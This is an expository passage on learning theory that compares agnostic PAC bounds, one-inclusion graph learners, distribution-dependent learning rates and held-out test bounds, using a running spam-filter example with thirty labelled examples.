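With noisy labels, no learner can be sure of matching the best rule in the class. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, calculated how far short of that rule every learner must fall on average, for the hardest distribution. The gap is about 0.17 √(d/n), or 5.4 percentage points for n = 30 and d = 3. For example, suppose three senders each write a third of the mail, and each sends either 62% or 38% spam. The learner sees about ten messages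 from each sender and can do no better than predict that sender's majority label. It picks the wrong label about 23% of the time, and each wrong choice raises the error on that sender's mail by 24 percentage points.

In the agnostic setting, minimising training error already achieves the best rate, although it fails to do so in the realizable one. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, explain why. The agnostic rate has to cover the noisiest distributions, so a learner can do worse than necessary on the easier ones and still meet it. A finer bound depends on L*, the true error of the best rule in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

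true error ≤ L* + 2·10⁸ [ √( L* (d + ln(48/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(48/δ)) / n ].

The corresponding lower bound has the same form with a much smaller constant. If L* is zero, only the last term remains, and it shrinks at the realizable rate. If L* is large, the square root dominates and gives the usual agnostic rate. Earlier learners came close to this rate. The bound for one had an additional factor of ln⁵(n/d) on the last term, which is 65 at n = 30 and d = 3. The bound for another, from Asilis and colleagues, had 2.1 L* in place of L*, so it could not go below 21% if the best rule was wrong 10% of the time.

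Labels can also follow a fixed rule outside the class, without any noise. A learner can then memorise the correct label of every input it has seen. Ben-David and colleagues show that the lack of noise makes learning easier if any two rules in the class disagree on only a limited number of inputs. But two lines in the plane can disagree on infinitely many points, and for such classes the worst case still takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples, as with noisy labels.

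### The printed constants

All these theorems have the right rate, but none of them gives a usable number for thirty examples. For d = 3 and δ = 0.05, the printed constants give the following:

| Learner | Limit on the true error | Examples needed for a limit below 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive vote (Hanneke) | 1,800 (d + ln(18/δ))/(n + 1) | about 16,000 |
| Vote of three (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy) | 10⁷ (d + ln(1/δ))/n | about 60 million |
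| Agnostic learner (Mathiasen and colleagues), L* = 0 | formula above | about 2 billion |
| The same learner, L* = 10% | formula above | about 49 quadrillion |

Larsen proves that a constant for bagging exists but does not say what it is.

The constants are large because the theorists did not try to make them small. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy first bound the share of inputs on which two predictors trained on blocks of m examples are both wrong at about 62,400(d + q)/m, where q is roughly ln(1/δ). Using three pairs of predictors and blocks of n/3 examples multiplies this bound by nine, and the step to high probability multiplies it by e. At δ = 0.05, the resulting bound would fall below 100% at about 9 million examples, and rounding the constant up to 10⁷ raises that to 60 million. Hanneke's proof works by induction on the number of examples, and up to about 7,000 examples it uses only the fact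 that an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

These theorists wanted to find the best rate, which a constant factor does not change. With a constant of 1, the realizable formula (d + ln(1/δ))/n would give a bound of 20% at thirty examples. The agnostic formula, with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(48/δ), would give 44% if the best rule were wrong 10% of the time.

The theorems on voting are also less useful as certificates, because they assume that some rule in the class is perfect, and thirty examples can't confirm that. The classical bound for a rule with no training errors holds without this assumption.

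### A learner with a constant of 1

In the 1980s, David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth designed the one-inclusion graph algorithm, a learner whose guarantee is nearly tight. It predicts the label of one new input at a time from that input and the training examples, without choosing a rule.

Suppose a filter may block at most one sender, so d = 1. The learner has three legitimate messages from three different senders, and a fourth message arrives from someone new. The learner first ignores the labels and lists every labelling of the four messages that the class allows. There are five, because the filter blocks either nobody or one of the four senders. The learner then draws an edge between any two labellings that differ on a single message, which connects "nobody" to each of the other four, and puts an arrow on each edge.

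To predict the fourth label, the learner finds the labellings that agree with the three known labels. These are "nobody" and "only the new sender", and the arrow on the edge between them points to the prediction. If all the arrows point to "nobody", the learner predicts that the new message is legitimate.

We hide each of the four labels in turn, and the learner predicts it from the other three. It is wrong exactly when the arrow on the relevant edge points away from the true labelling, so its total number of errors is the number of arrows that leave the true labelling. If all the arrows point to "nobody", the learner makes no errors when nobody is a spammer and one error otherwise. If they all pointed away from "nobody", it would make four errors when nobody was a spammer.

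Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that for any class of VC dimension d, one can choose the arrows so that at most d of them leave any labelling. The n training examples and the new one are independent draws from the same source, so each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one. The learner would err on at most d of them if each were the new one in turn, so its expected error is at most d/(n + 1). This is called a leave-one-out argument.

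For n = 30 and d = 3, the bound d/(n + 1) is 3/31, or 9.7%. The proof loses no constant factor, and later work showed that no learner can improve on this bound in general. The method is also feasible at this size, because lines can label 31 points in the plane in only 932 ways and a computer can list them all.

For linear classifiers on 768 numbers, the bound d/(n + 1) is 769/31, which is useless because it exceeds 1. The argument also works for partial classes, whose rules may be undefined on some inputs. Suppose every text is a vector of length 1 and a flat surface through the origin is defined only on texts at least γ away from it. Then at most 1/γ² texts can take every possible labelling, whatever the number of dimensions. If such a surface separates the two classes with γ = 0.5, d is at most 4 and the expected error is at most 13%. With γ = 0.1, d can be as large as 100, and the bound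 again exceeds 1. Zou (2026) showed in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* that partial classes also have the usual agnostic rate when the labels are noisy.

### What the 9.7% leaves out

The 9.7% bounds the expected error. Markov's inequality turns it into a bound that holds with 95% probability by dividing by δ = 0.05, which gives a vacuous 194%. In 2004 Warmuth conjectured that the one-inclusion graph algorithm always has a high-probability bound with the same rate as the lower bound. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) disproved this.

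Their counterexample also uses the class that blocks at most one sender. Suppose sixty senders write equal shares of the mail, none is a spammer, and the thirty training messages come from thirty different senders. For every set of 31 senders, the rule of at most d outgoing arrows allows one arrow to point away from "nobody", and each such arrow makes the learner wrongly block one new sender for one particular training sample. If these wrong arrows are spread at random, each sample has about one of them, which does little harm. But Aden-Ali and colleagues use an error-correcting code to concentrate them on at least one sample in 61, while ensuring that no set of 31 senders needs two wrong arrows. For the chosen samples, the learner wrongly blocks all thirty unseen senders, so its error is 50%. The expected error is still at most 1/31, but a user with one of the bad samples could not tell.

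They extend this to most classes of practical interest, including lines in the plane. For each of these classes, some permitted choice of arrows gives a high-probability bound no better than Markov's inequality, apart from a constant. For some classes, another choice achieves the best possible rate.

A vote repairs the problem for every class. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, run the one-inclusion algorithm on the first quarter of the examples, then on one more example at a time, and let all the resulting predictors vote. A predictor that has seen t examples errs on the next one with a probability of at most about d/t. Added up over the whole sample, these come to about d ln n, which would bring the logarithm back, but over the last three quarters they come to only d ln 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote has a true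 error of at most

9.64 (d + ln(2/δ))/n.

This is by far the smallest constant published for these learners. For d = 3, the resulting bound is 215% at 30 examples, falls below 100% at 65 and reaches 50% at 129. For lines, the ordinary ghost-sample bound with the exact count of labellings is still tighter at these sizes, giving 114% at 30 examples and reaching 50% at 80. The optimal learner's bound becomes the tighter one only between 5,000 and 6,000 examples, when both limit the error to about 1.1%.

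The one-inclusion algorithm also requires a rule in the class that labels everything correctly. A single mislabelled message can produce a labelling that is not in the graph, so the learner has no arrow to follow. Mathiasen and colleagues therefore extend the graph to all 2^n labellings of n examples, and allow more arrows to leave a labelling the further it is from the class. To choose the directions, they consider hiding each label with a coin toss and fitting the best rule to the visible ones. If two labellings differ only on one hidden label, they lead to the same fitted rule, which agrees with exactly one of them on that label. Averaging over the coin tosses gives each labelling a share of the edge between them, and a theorem about matchings turns the shares into arrows.

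The resulting leave-one-out error rate is at most q + 120 √(dq/n) + 7,202 d/n, where q is the lowest training error in the class. If q is zero and d = 3, this bound falls below 100% only after 21,606 examples. The original guarantee of d/(n + 1), which assumes the class contains a perfect rule, falls below 100% after two examples.

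## Error on one fixed distribution, and what the sample can prove about it

The worst-case guarantees for a class of VC dimension d shrink like d/n, where n is the number of examples. Error on a user's own fixed distribution can fall much faster, because the guarantees cover the hardest distribution at each n, and the hardest distribution for thirty examples is not the hardest for three hundred.

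The lower bound from rare senders shows this. In that bound, each rare sender writes 1/(n + 1) of the mail, so the distribution changes with n. Suppose instead that two rare senders each write a fixed share p, a third sender writes the rest, and the learner tosses a coin for any sender it has not seen. Its expected error is then almost exactly p(1 − p)^n.

| Share of each rare sender | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 300 |
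|---|---|---|---|
| 1/31 | 1.21% | 0.12% | 0.0002% |
| 1/101 | 0.73% | 0.37% | 0.05% |
| 1/301 | 0.30% | 0.24% | 0.12% |

The largest error in each column is in a different row. A bound that holds for all distributions can't be lower than these largest errors, which fall by a factor of ten between n = 30 and n = 300, while the error in the first row falls by a factor of about 7,000. In 1996, András Antos and Gábor Lugosi objected to the classical lower bounds because the worst distribution can change with the sample size.

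### An error that falls exponentially

In the example of the 1,024 word lists, suppose the true list contains only "prize", half of all messages contain that word, and each of the other nine words appears independently in 40% of messages. A list that adds one of the nine to "prize" mislabels 20% of messages, and every other wrong list mislabels more.

A list with one extra word fits n messages with probability 0.8^n, and a list with several extra words fits only if each extra word would have fitted on its own. The probability that any wrong list fits is therefore at most about 9 × 0.8^n. (Lists without "prize" are wrong half the time, so they add very little to this probability.) The bound is 1.1% at n = 30 and about one in 72,000 at n = 60. In about 99% of samples of thirty messages, a learner that fits the data has found the true list and will never make an error.

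The user still gets only the 28% bound, because the sample does not show that every wrong list has an error of at least 20%. A user who knew this could certify an error of zero with 45 messages, because the bound for 1,024 rules then drops below 20% and only the true list has an error that low.

The same reasoning works for every finite class. If ε is now the smallest nonzero error in the class, the chance that a bad predictor fits the data is at most M(1 − ε)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows.

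### Three possible rates

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, worked out how fast the error can fall for every class, finite or infinite, when the distribution stays fixed and the setting is realizable. A class is learnable at a rate R(n) if some learner has an expected error of at most C·R(cn) on every realizable distribution, where C and c may depend on the distribution. PAC learning requires the same constants for all distributions. Apart from trivial classes with one or two predictors, the best rate for a class is exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

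Two similar filters show the difference between the first two. One calls a message spam if it contains at least t links, where t is a whole number. Suppose 10% of messages contain t − 1 links and 10% contain t. Once the learner has seen one of each, it knows t. The probability that a sample lacks at least one of the two kinds is at most 8.5% for thirty messages and 0.4% for sixty, so the error falls exponentially even though t has infinitely many possible values.

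The other filter compares a score between 0 and 1 with a threshold that can be any real number. If the scores are spread evenly, a sample of n examples always leaves a gap around the threshold. A learner that guesses the middle of the gap has an expected error of about 1/(2n), so doubling the data only halves the error.

Bousquet and colleagues trace the difference to a game in which each question asks for the label of an input and may depend on earlier answers. If the questions can be planned to go on forever, with any sequence of answers so far fitting some predictor in the class, then the class has an infinite Littlestone tree and its rate is no better than 1/n. For real thresholds, the next question can always be about a point inside the remaining interval. For link counts, the answer "spam" to a message with twenty links leaves at most 21 thresholds, so the game soon ends.

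Learning can be arbitrarily slow when the questions can name more and more inputs at once with every combination of labels still possible, as in the class of all functions. Some learner has error that goes to zero on every distribution. But for any learner and any sequence that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the learner's error exceeds the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes.

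The VC dimension does not determine which of these cases applies. For example, suppose there are infinitely many companies, and company k has k addresses. Only one company sends spam, and it may use any subset of its addresses. The class of possible spam rules has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. But the first spam message identifies the company, which leaves finitely many rules, and the error falls exponentially. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three cases to any fixed number of labels.

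This theory is consistent with the exponential curves that Cohn and Tesauro measured with inputs of zeros and ones, but does not explain them. When each input consists of fifty zeros and ones, there are only finitely many linear classifiers, so the rate must eventually be exponential. But some of those classifiers differ from the majority rule on only one of the 2^50 possible inputs. The bound M(1 − ε)^n therefore stays above 1 until n exceeds 10^15, and the experiments used a few hundred examples.

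### What the finer analysis adds

The constants C and c were the missing part of this theory. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, separated what depends on the class from what depends on the distribution. Their learner satisfies, for every n,

expected error ≤ 8d′/n + C e^(−cn).

Here d′ is the VCL dimension of the class. It is the largest k for which there is an endless game where each question is about k inputs and every combination of labels for them is still possible after the earlier answers. It is never larger than d. For the word lists and the link counts it is 0, so only the exponential term remains. For real thresholds it is 1, and for lines in the plane it is 2. The first term is unavoidable up to a constant, because for every learner there is one fixed distribution on which the expected error is at least d′/(100n) for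 infinitely many n.

For lines and thirty examples, 8d′/n is already 53%, and the user can't compute the exponential term because C and c depend on the unknown distribution. An equivalent statement in the 2023 paper resembles a PAC guarantee, with a sample complexity of order d′ ln(1/δ)/ε, but it applies only once n has passed a "kick-in time" that also depends on the distribution. A user can't tell whether thirty examples are enough to pass it. Bousquet and colleagues note that their results describe the asymptotic rate and don't describe the error at any finite number of samples.

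### Average error of linear classifiers

Physicists have calculated whole learning curves, constants included, under much stronger assumptions. In their standard model, each input consists of d independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. A randomly drawn linear rule through the origin assigns the labels without noise, and n and d go to infinity at a fixed ratio. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) collects the results for large n/d. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) confirms two of them and adds ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights.

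| Learner | Expected error for large n/d | Value at n = 10d |
|---|---|---|
| A random classifier among those that fit the data | 0.625 d/n | 6.3% |
| The classifier with the largest margin | 0.500 d/n | 5.0% |
| Bayes-optimal prediction | 0.442 d/n | 4.4% |
| Ridge regression | 0.24 √(d/n) | 7.6% |

Bayes-optimal prediction takes a vote among all classifiers that fit the data, and no method has a lower average error in this model. The formula for its error came from a non-rigorous technique in statistical physics, and Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved it correct in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017). Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression, a routine method, comes within about 0.001 percentage points of that error with a tuned penalty on large weights.

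They also plotted classical bounds for the same problem. The square-root form of the VC bound decreases only like √(d/n), and so does a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. Some classifiers do have a gap of that order between training error and true error, so the slow rate is not a flaw in the proofs. A bound based on the margin is even worse, since it grows with more data.

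The formulas describe a limit, so they can be inaccurate for small problems. For lines through the origin in the plane, the exact average errors at n = 30 are 2.2% for a random line that fits the sample and 1.6% for the middle one, while the formulas give 4.2% and 2.9%. Buhot and colleagues also found in simulations that the average error was lower than predicted in fewer dimensions. But the error varied more between training sets, and this increase was larger than the drop in the average, so an unlucky sample could still give a worse classifier than the formula predicts.

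With thirty examples of 768 numbers each, n/d is 0.04, far outside the range of the table. The equation that Buhot and colleagues give for the Bayes-optimal case puts the error at about 45%, and reaching 10% takes about 3,150 examples. Text classifiers trained on a few dozen examples often do much better than 45%, presumably because the text encoder separates the classes along a few directions. The physicists' model assumes that the true rule may point in any direction. The average-case curve is therefore pessimistic here too, although it is exact under its own assumptions.

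### Good performance that the user cannot certify

Even when the error is low on the user's distribution, the sample may be too small to show it. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) illustrates this with a domain of N points and a class in which every rule gives the same label to all but at most √N of them. If the points are a million senders, for example, either at most 1,000 are spammers or at most 1,000 are not.

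Suppose every sender writes the same amount of mail, and a learner sees one labelled message and predicts that label for every sender. With probability at least 99.9%, the message has the majority label, and the learner is then wrong on at most 0.1% of the mail. Its expected error after this one example is at most about 0.2%.

This depends on the mail being evenly spread. If all of it came from just 2,000 of the senders, half of them spammers, the same learner would be wrong half the time. Thirty unlabelled messages hardly help to rule this out, because 2,000 senders with equal shares would produce thirty messages from different senders about 80% of the time, and a million senders would almost always do so. If m messages contain no repeated sender, they could still come from a pool of only about m² senders, of whom up to 1,000 could have the minority label. To certify an error near 0.1%,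 the pool must be close to a million senders. Checking that a pool has about N senders takes on the order of √N unlabelled messages, which is 1,000 here. Dughmi and Pour note that uniformity tests can do this with about that many.

The labels can also be used to bound the error, but only loosely. If thirty labelled messages all carry the same label, the finite-class bound for the two rules "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam" gives an upper limit of 11.6% on the error of the rule that fits them. This limit is valid for any distribution of mail, but it is more than a hundred times the true error.

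### Certifiable rates and their cost

Dughmi and Pour define a certifier as a function that turns the unlabelled sample into a bound on the learner's expected error. A certifier is sound if its average output is at least that error on every distribution, including those the learner was not designed for. A rate is certifiable if, for each distribution of inputs, some learner tailored to that distribution has a sound certifier whose average output stays within the rate.

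The definition responds to an older negative result. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi found a class for which no learner that knows nothing about the distribution of inputs can do about as well as one that knows it exactly. The informed learner's error goes quickly to zero as the sample grows, but for every learner without that knowledge and every sample size, there is some distribution on which it does little better than guessing.

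If the uninformed learner only has to match certifiable rates, it can do so for every class. Dughmi and Pour prove that if a tailored learner can certify some error with m examples, the one-inclusion learner, given about e·m²/η labelled examples, has an expected error of at most e times that error plus η, where e is 2.718. The square comes from the birthday effect. A certifier with m draws cannot distinguish the true distribution from one that spreads its weight evenly over a fixed multiple of m² points drawn from it. A sound certificate must therefore also hold for the second distribution, on which the one-inclusion learner is nearly as good as possible once it has about as many examples as there are points.

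For at least one class, no learner succeeds with fewer than nearly m² examples, so the quadratic increase cannot be avoided in general. For m = 30 and η = 5%, the theorem requires about 49,000 examples. It therefore gives no usable number at small sizes, but it does identify the obstacle. If a learner without prior knowledge cannot match an informed one even with quadratically more data, then the informed learner's low error could not have been certified from the inputs either.

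### Models with more freedom than data

In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than a dozen formulas that estimate a neural network's true error from the training set and the trained network, and found none that was tight in all their experiments. Nagarajan and Kolter had already given a theoretical reason to doubt the usual approach, uniform convergence, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They constructed classifiers with a small test error ε for which uniform convergence gives a bound above 1 − ε, even if the bound covers only the classifiers that training can produce.

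Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a broader result in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. The 769 equally likely texts that a linear classifier on 768 numbers can label in every possible way illustrate it. Suppose coin tosses decide the true labels, and two learners each receive thirty labelled texts. The first learner ignores them and outputs a fixed classifier, which happens to be the true one. The second picks at random among the labellings that fit them. The first has an error of zero, while the second averages at least 48%, as before.

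Someone who sees only the training set and the resulting classifier can't tell the two cases apart, because in both they see a random labelling of 769 texts and thirty examples that agree with it. Any formula that uses only this information must give the same answer in both cases, so it is off by at least 24 percentage points in one of them. A formula that never underestimates the error has to give 48%, which is useless for the learner that was right.

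The general theorem applies to every class with a large VC dimension d when the number of examples n is at most d/2. Any estimate of the error is off by about (d − n)/(4d) or more, which is at least 1/8, on about half of the combinations of learner and distribution in one of two such groups. The theorem doesn't apply to lines in the plane, because thirty examples are far more than d/2.

Knowing the learning algorithm does not always help us bound its error from a sample. Suppose each input consists of forty yes-or-no answers, and the label depends on whether the number of yeses to certain questions is odd or even. A learner assumes that only the first thirty questions matter. In about 29% of samples of thirty random inputs, exactly one rule on those thirty questions fits the labels, whatever the true rule is. That rule is the true one if the assumption is right, but its error is 50% if the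 assumption is wrong, because any two different rules of this type disagree on half of all inputs. The training set and the learner's code can be the same in both cases, so we cannot determine the error from them.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for every deterministic learner with this type of preference and at least six examples, any estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 32% on some distribution. In a version with eleven labels, the estimate is off by 45 points with probability at least 40%. They describe this as a trade-off in which a learner that does well on the rules it favours can't also have a bound that is tight for every distribution.

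A follow-up paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), relates the existence of a tight bound to how much the true error can still vary once the sample is known. In the example with forty questions, the true error is either 0 or 50%, so no function of the sample can determine it. One of the paper's theorems applies only when n is at most √d/10. With thirty examples, the VC dimension d must therefore be at least 90,000, which excludes linear classifiers on 768 numbers but not large neural networks.

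### Ways around the impossibility

These theorems rule out a bound that is tight for all distributions and, in the first theorem, for all learners. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a bound for such models should state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for.

An assumption about the distribution can be very effective, as the certificate of zero error for the word lists showed. But if the assumption is false, the certificate may be false too, and the sample usually isn't enough to test the assumption.

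A preference among predictors is safer than an assumption, because poorly chosen weights in the Occam's razor bound make it looser but leave it valid. This is compatible with the impossibility results, which rule out only a bound that is tight everywhere. PAC-Bayes bounds express such preferences as a prior distribution.

Restricting the algorithm also makes tight bounds possible. If a learner always outputs the same predictor, its training error estimates its true error well. The 2025 paper shows that tight bounds also exist for algorithms that are stable enough, whose error changes little when we remove several training examples. It is hard to find a learner that is both stable and accurate when trained on thirty examples.

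Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may not care about uniform tightness, since it is often possible to test how tight a bound is for a particular model. They also exempt validation sets from their results, because the estimator in the theorems has no labelled examples that the learner never used. In the example with 769 texts, even a handful of such examples would usually distinguish the learner that was right from the one that guessed. They regard validation as a measurement that gives little insight into why a model generalises, but a user deciding whether to rely on one model needs the measurement more than the explanation.

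## Bounds from held-out examples

Held-out examples are labelled examples that a user keeps out of training and uses only to count errors. The user fixes the predictor before looking at them, so it no longer matters how many other predictors the learning method could have chosen. In the exchange between learner and verifier that Guan and colleagues describe, the learner now commits to one predictor before the verifier draws the examples and counts the errors.

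Suppose the predictor has a true error of p. Each held-out example is then like a toss of a coin that shows "error" with probability p, and the tosses are independent. The number of errors in n tests therefore has a binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly k errors is

C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n examples. Neither the size of the class nor its VC dimension appears in this formula. A line in the plane and a network with a billion weights have the same bound if they make the same number of errors on the same number of held-out examples.

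### Three bounds for the same count

To bound p after seeing k errors, the user looks for the largest p that still makes so few errors reasonably likely. The binomial tail bound is the largest p for which

P(k errors or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) ≥ δ, with i running from 0 to k.

This bound falls below the true error only if the test produces so few errors that the probability of seeing that few was below δ, so with δ = 5% it fails at most 5% of the time. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the construction in 1934 as an interval, with half of δ assigned to each end. For thirty tests without an error, the upper end of their interval is 11.6%. A user who needs only an upper bound can assign all of δ to that end, which lowers it to 9.5%.

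Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, note that this bound is tight among test-set bounds for predictions that are simply right or wrong. It still leaves a little of δ unused because the number of errors is a whole number. If the true error is 23%, for example, the bound falls below it only when there are two or fewer errors on thirty test examples, which happens 1.9% of the time rather than the allowed 5%. Adding a random number to the calculation uses the rest of δ, but two users with the same data could then get different bounds.

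The Chernoff bound replaces the binomial sum with a simpler expression that is never smaller. For an observed error rate q = k/n below p, the probability of k errors or fewer is at most e^(−n kl(q, p)), where kl is the binary kl defined earlier. Setting this equal to δ gives the condition

kl(q, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n,

and the bound is the largest p that satisfies it. No formula solves this for p, but kl(q, p) grows steadily as p moves up from q, so repeated halving finds the answer. With three errors in thirty, q is 0.1 and the limit is 0.0999. The middle of the range from 0.1 to 1 is 0.55, where kl is 0.453, which is too large. The next midpoint, 0.325, gives 0.141, still too large, and 0.2125 gives 0.045, which is within the limit. After about ten halvings the answer has settled at 28.2%.

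With no errors, the binomial sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, which equals e^(−n kl(0, p)), so the first two bounds agree. When there are errors, the Chernoff bound is looser. For example, if the true error is 24%, the probability of three or fewer errors in thirty tests is 4.8%, but the Chernoff expression gives 14%.

Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, which is 22.3 percentage points for thirty tests, whatever the number of errors.

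| Errors in 30 tests | Binomial tail | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 17.7% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| 6 | 35.7% | 41.0% | 42.3% |

With three errors in thirty examples, using the binomial distribution directly gives a bound more than four percentage points tighter than the Chernoff bound, and any statistics package can compute it. Seldin calls this gain minor, which is true for large test sets. Even with ten errors in thirty, the binomial bound stays just below 50%. Textbook approximations to the Chernoff bound can be looser than Hoeffding's bound at this size. Seldin's, q + √(2q ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n, gives 44% for three errors.

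For the 1,024 word lists, three errors on thirty held-out messages gave an upper limit of 23.9% on the error rate, half the limit of about 48% from three errors on thirty training messages.

### Splitting thirty examples

The comparison is unfair, however, because a user who holds out thirty examples needs others for training. If only thirty labelled examples are available and twelve go to training, testing on the other eighteen gives a bound of 15.3% with no errors. One error raises it to 23.8%, and two raise it to 31.0%.

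Seldin points out that a single held-out example gives an error rate of either 0 or 100%, while a single training example usually leads to a predictor that gives every input the same label. He offers no general rule for choosing a split between these extremes. One way to compare splits is to set a goal, such as an error bound below 25%, and calculate how often each split would reach it if the predictor's true error were 10%.

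| Training examples | Test examples | Bound with no errors | Errors allowed for a bound below 25% | Chance of success at a true error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 22.1% | 0 | 28% |
| 12 | 18 | 15.3% | 1 | 45% |
| 6 | 24 | 11.7% | 2 | 56% |
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% | 3 | 65% |

The last column assumes a true error of 10% in every row, although training on fewer examples usually produces a worse predictor. If training on six examples instead of twelve raised the true error from 10% to 20%, the chance of success would fall from 45% to 11%. The last row applies to predictors that need no labelled examples, such as a rule written by an expert.

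A user who has tested the predictor may want to retrain it on all thirty examples before using it. The new predictor will often be better, but the certificate holds only for the tested one, and no held-out examples remain to test the new one. Seldin also recommends shuffling the examples before splitting them, unless their order matters, because a file may list them alphabetically or by date.

Foong and colleagues study learning from about thirty examples because holding some out then noticeably harms the predictor. In their experiments, the binomial tail bound on held-out examples still gave better guarantees than the PAC-Bayes bounds, which use all the data for training.

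### Rare failures

If none of n tests fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error is about 3/n. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, and ln 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For thirty tests it gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%.

The rule also gives the number of tests needed to support a claim. At 95% confidence, the claim that a predictor fails at most 1% of the time requires 299 tests with no failures, and a claim of at most 0.1% requires 2,995. At 99% confidence, the 1% claim requires 459. If one test fails, the 1% claim requires 473 tests in total at 95% confidence.

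Thirty tests are therefore nearly useless for detecting rare failures. A filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate message in twenty has a 21% chance of passing thirty tests on legitimate mail. Detection is usually even less likely, because only some of the test messages are legitimate. If the test set contains six legitimate messages and the filter labels all six correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for legitimate mail is 39%, however many spam messages it labels correctly.

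### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. The user splits the thirty examples into, say, ten groups of three, called folds. For each fold, the learner trains on the other 27 examples and predicts the three it has not seen. The average error over all thirty predictions is the cross-validation estimate. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single example, so the learner trains thirty times, each time on the other 29 examples.

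In ten-fold cross-validation on thirty examples, each prediction is made on an example held out from training, but the binomial bound does not apply to the total number of errors. The predictions come from ten different predictors, none of which is the one the user finally trains on all thirty examples. They are also not independent, because any two of the ten training sets share 24 of their 27 examples. Each fold does give a valid bound for its own predictor, but even with no errors on its three test examples, that bound on the error rate is 63%.

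The leave-one-out estimate can be far from the true error. Suppose coin tosses decide the labels of the messages, and a learner counts the spam messages in its training set and labels every new message spam if the count is odd and legitimate if it is even. If the thirty messages include an even number of spam messages, leave-one-out finds no errors. Leaving out a spam message makes the count odd, so the learner predicts spam, and leaving out a legitimate one keeps it even, so the learner predicts legitimate. If the number of spam messages is odd, every prediction is wrong. The estimate is therefore 0% or 100% with equal probability, which averages to the true error of 50% but is wrong on every sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same point about prediction intervals from cross-validation, which have no guarantee without further assumptions.

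Real learners are less extreme, but cross-validation still does not measure the error of the predictor in use. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that, for least-squares linear regression with normally distributed noise and fixed inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the fitted model. An unusually low estimate therefore does not make it more likely that the model is unusually good. The estimate tracks the average error over many training sets of about the same size. That average helps a researcher compare learning methods, but it gives at most an expected guarantee, and a user with one model needs a certificate.

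The usual error bars around the estimate are also too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features each, only four of which mattered, so that even the best possible classifier was wrong 20% of the time. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to work as intended. The standard calculation treats the 90 results as independent and so underestimates how much their average varies. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet had already proved that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of that variation from one run of cross-validation. Bates and colleagues propose estimating it by running cross-validation again inside each fold. In many of their simulations this nested version brought the coverage close to the intended level, but there is no guarantee that it does so for every learner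 and distribution.

### Losses between 0 and 1

Some tests have results between right and wrong. A grader may give a summary half marks, and a forecast of a 70% chance of rain may receive a larger or smaller loss depending on the weather. When losses can take any value between 0 and 1, the binomial distribution no longer applies, but the Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds still hold for the mean loss. They can be very loose, though, because they allow for as much variation as there would be if every loss were either 0 or 1 and the mean were the same.

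Suppose thirty summaries each lose exactly half a mark. The Hoeffding bound on the mean loss is 72% and the Chernoff bound is 71%, although the sample shows no variation. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the variance estimated from the data, which is zero here, but the version in Seldin's book still gives 80% because it adds 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)), which is 30 percentage points at n = 30.

Norbert Gaffke proposed a much tighter bound in 2005. It adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss, 1, to the sample. It then gives the 31 losses random weights that add up to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely, and takes the weighted average. The bound is the 95th percentile of this average. In the example, the average is one half plus half the weight of the imaginary example. The 95th percentile of that weight is 9.5%, so the bound is 54.8%. For losses that are only 0 or 1, Gaffke's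 bound is the same as the binomial tail bound.

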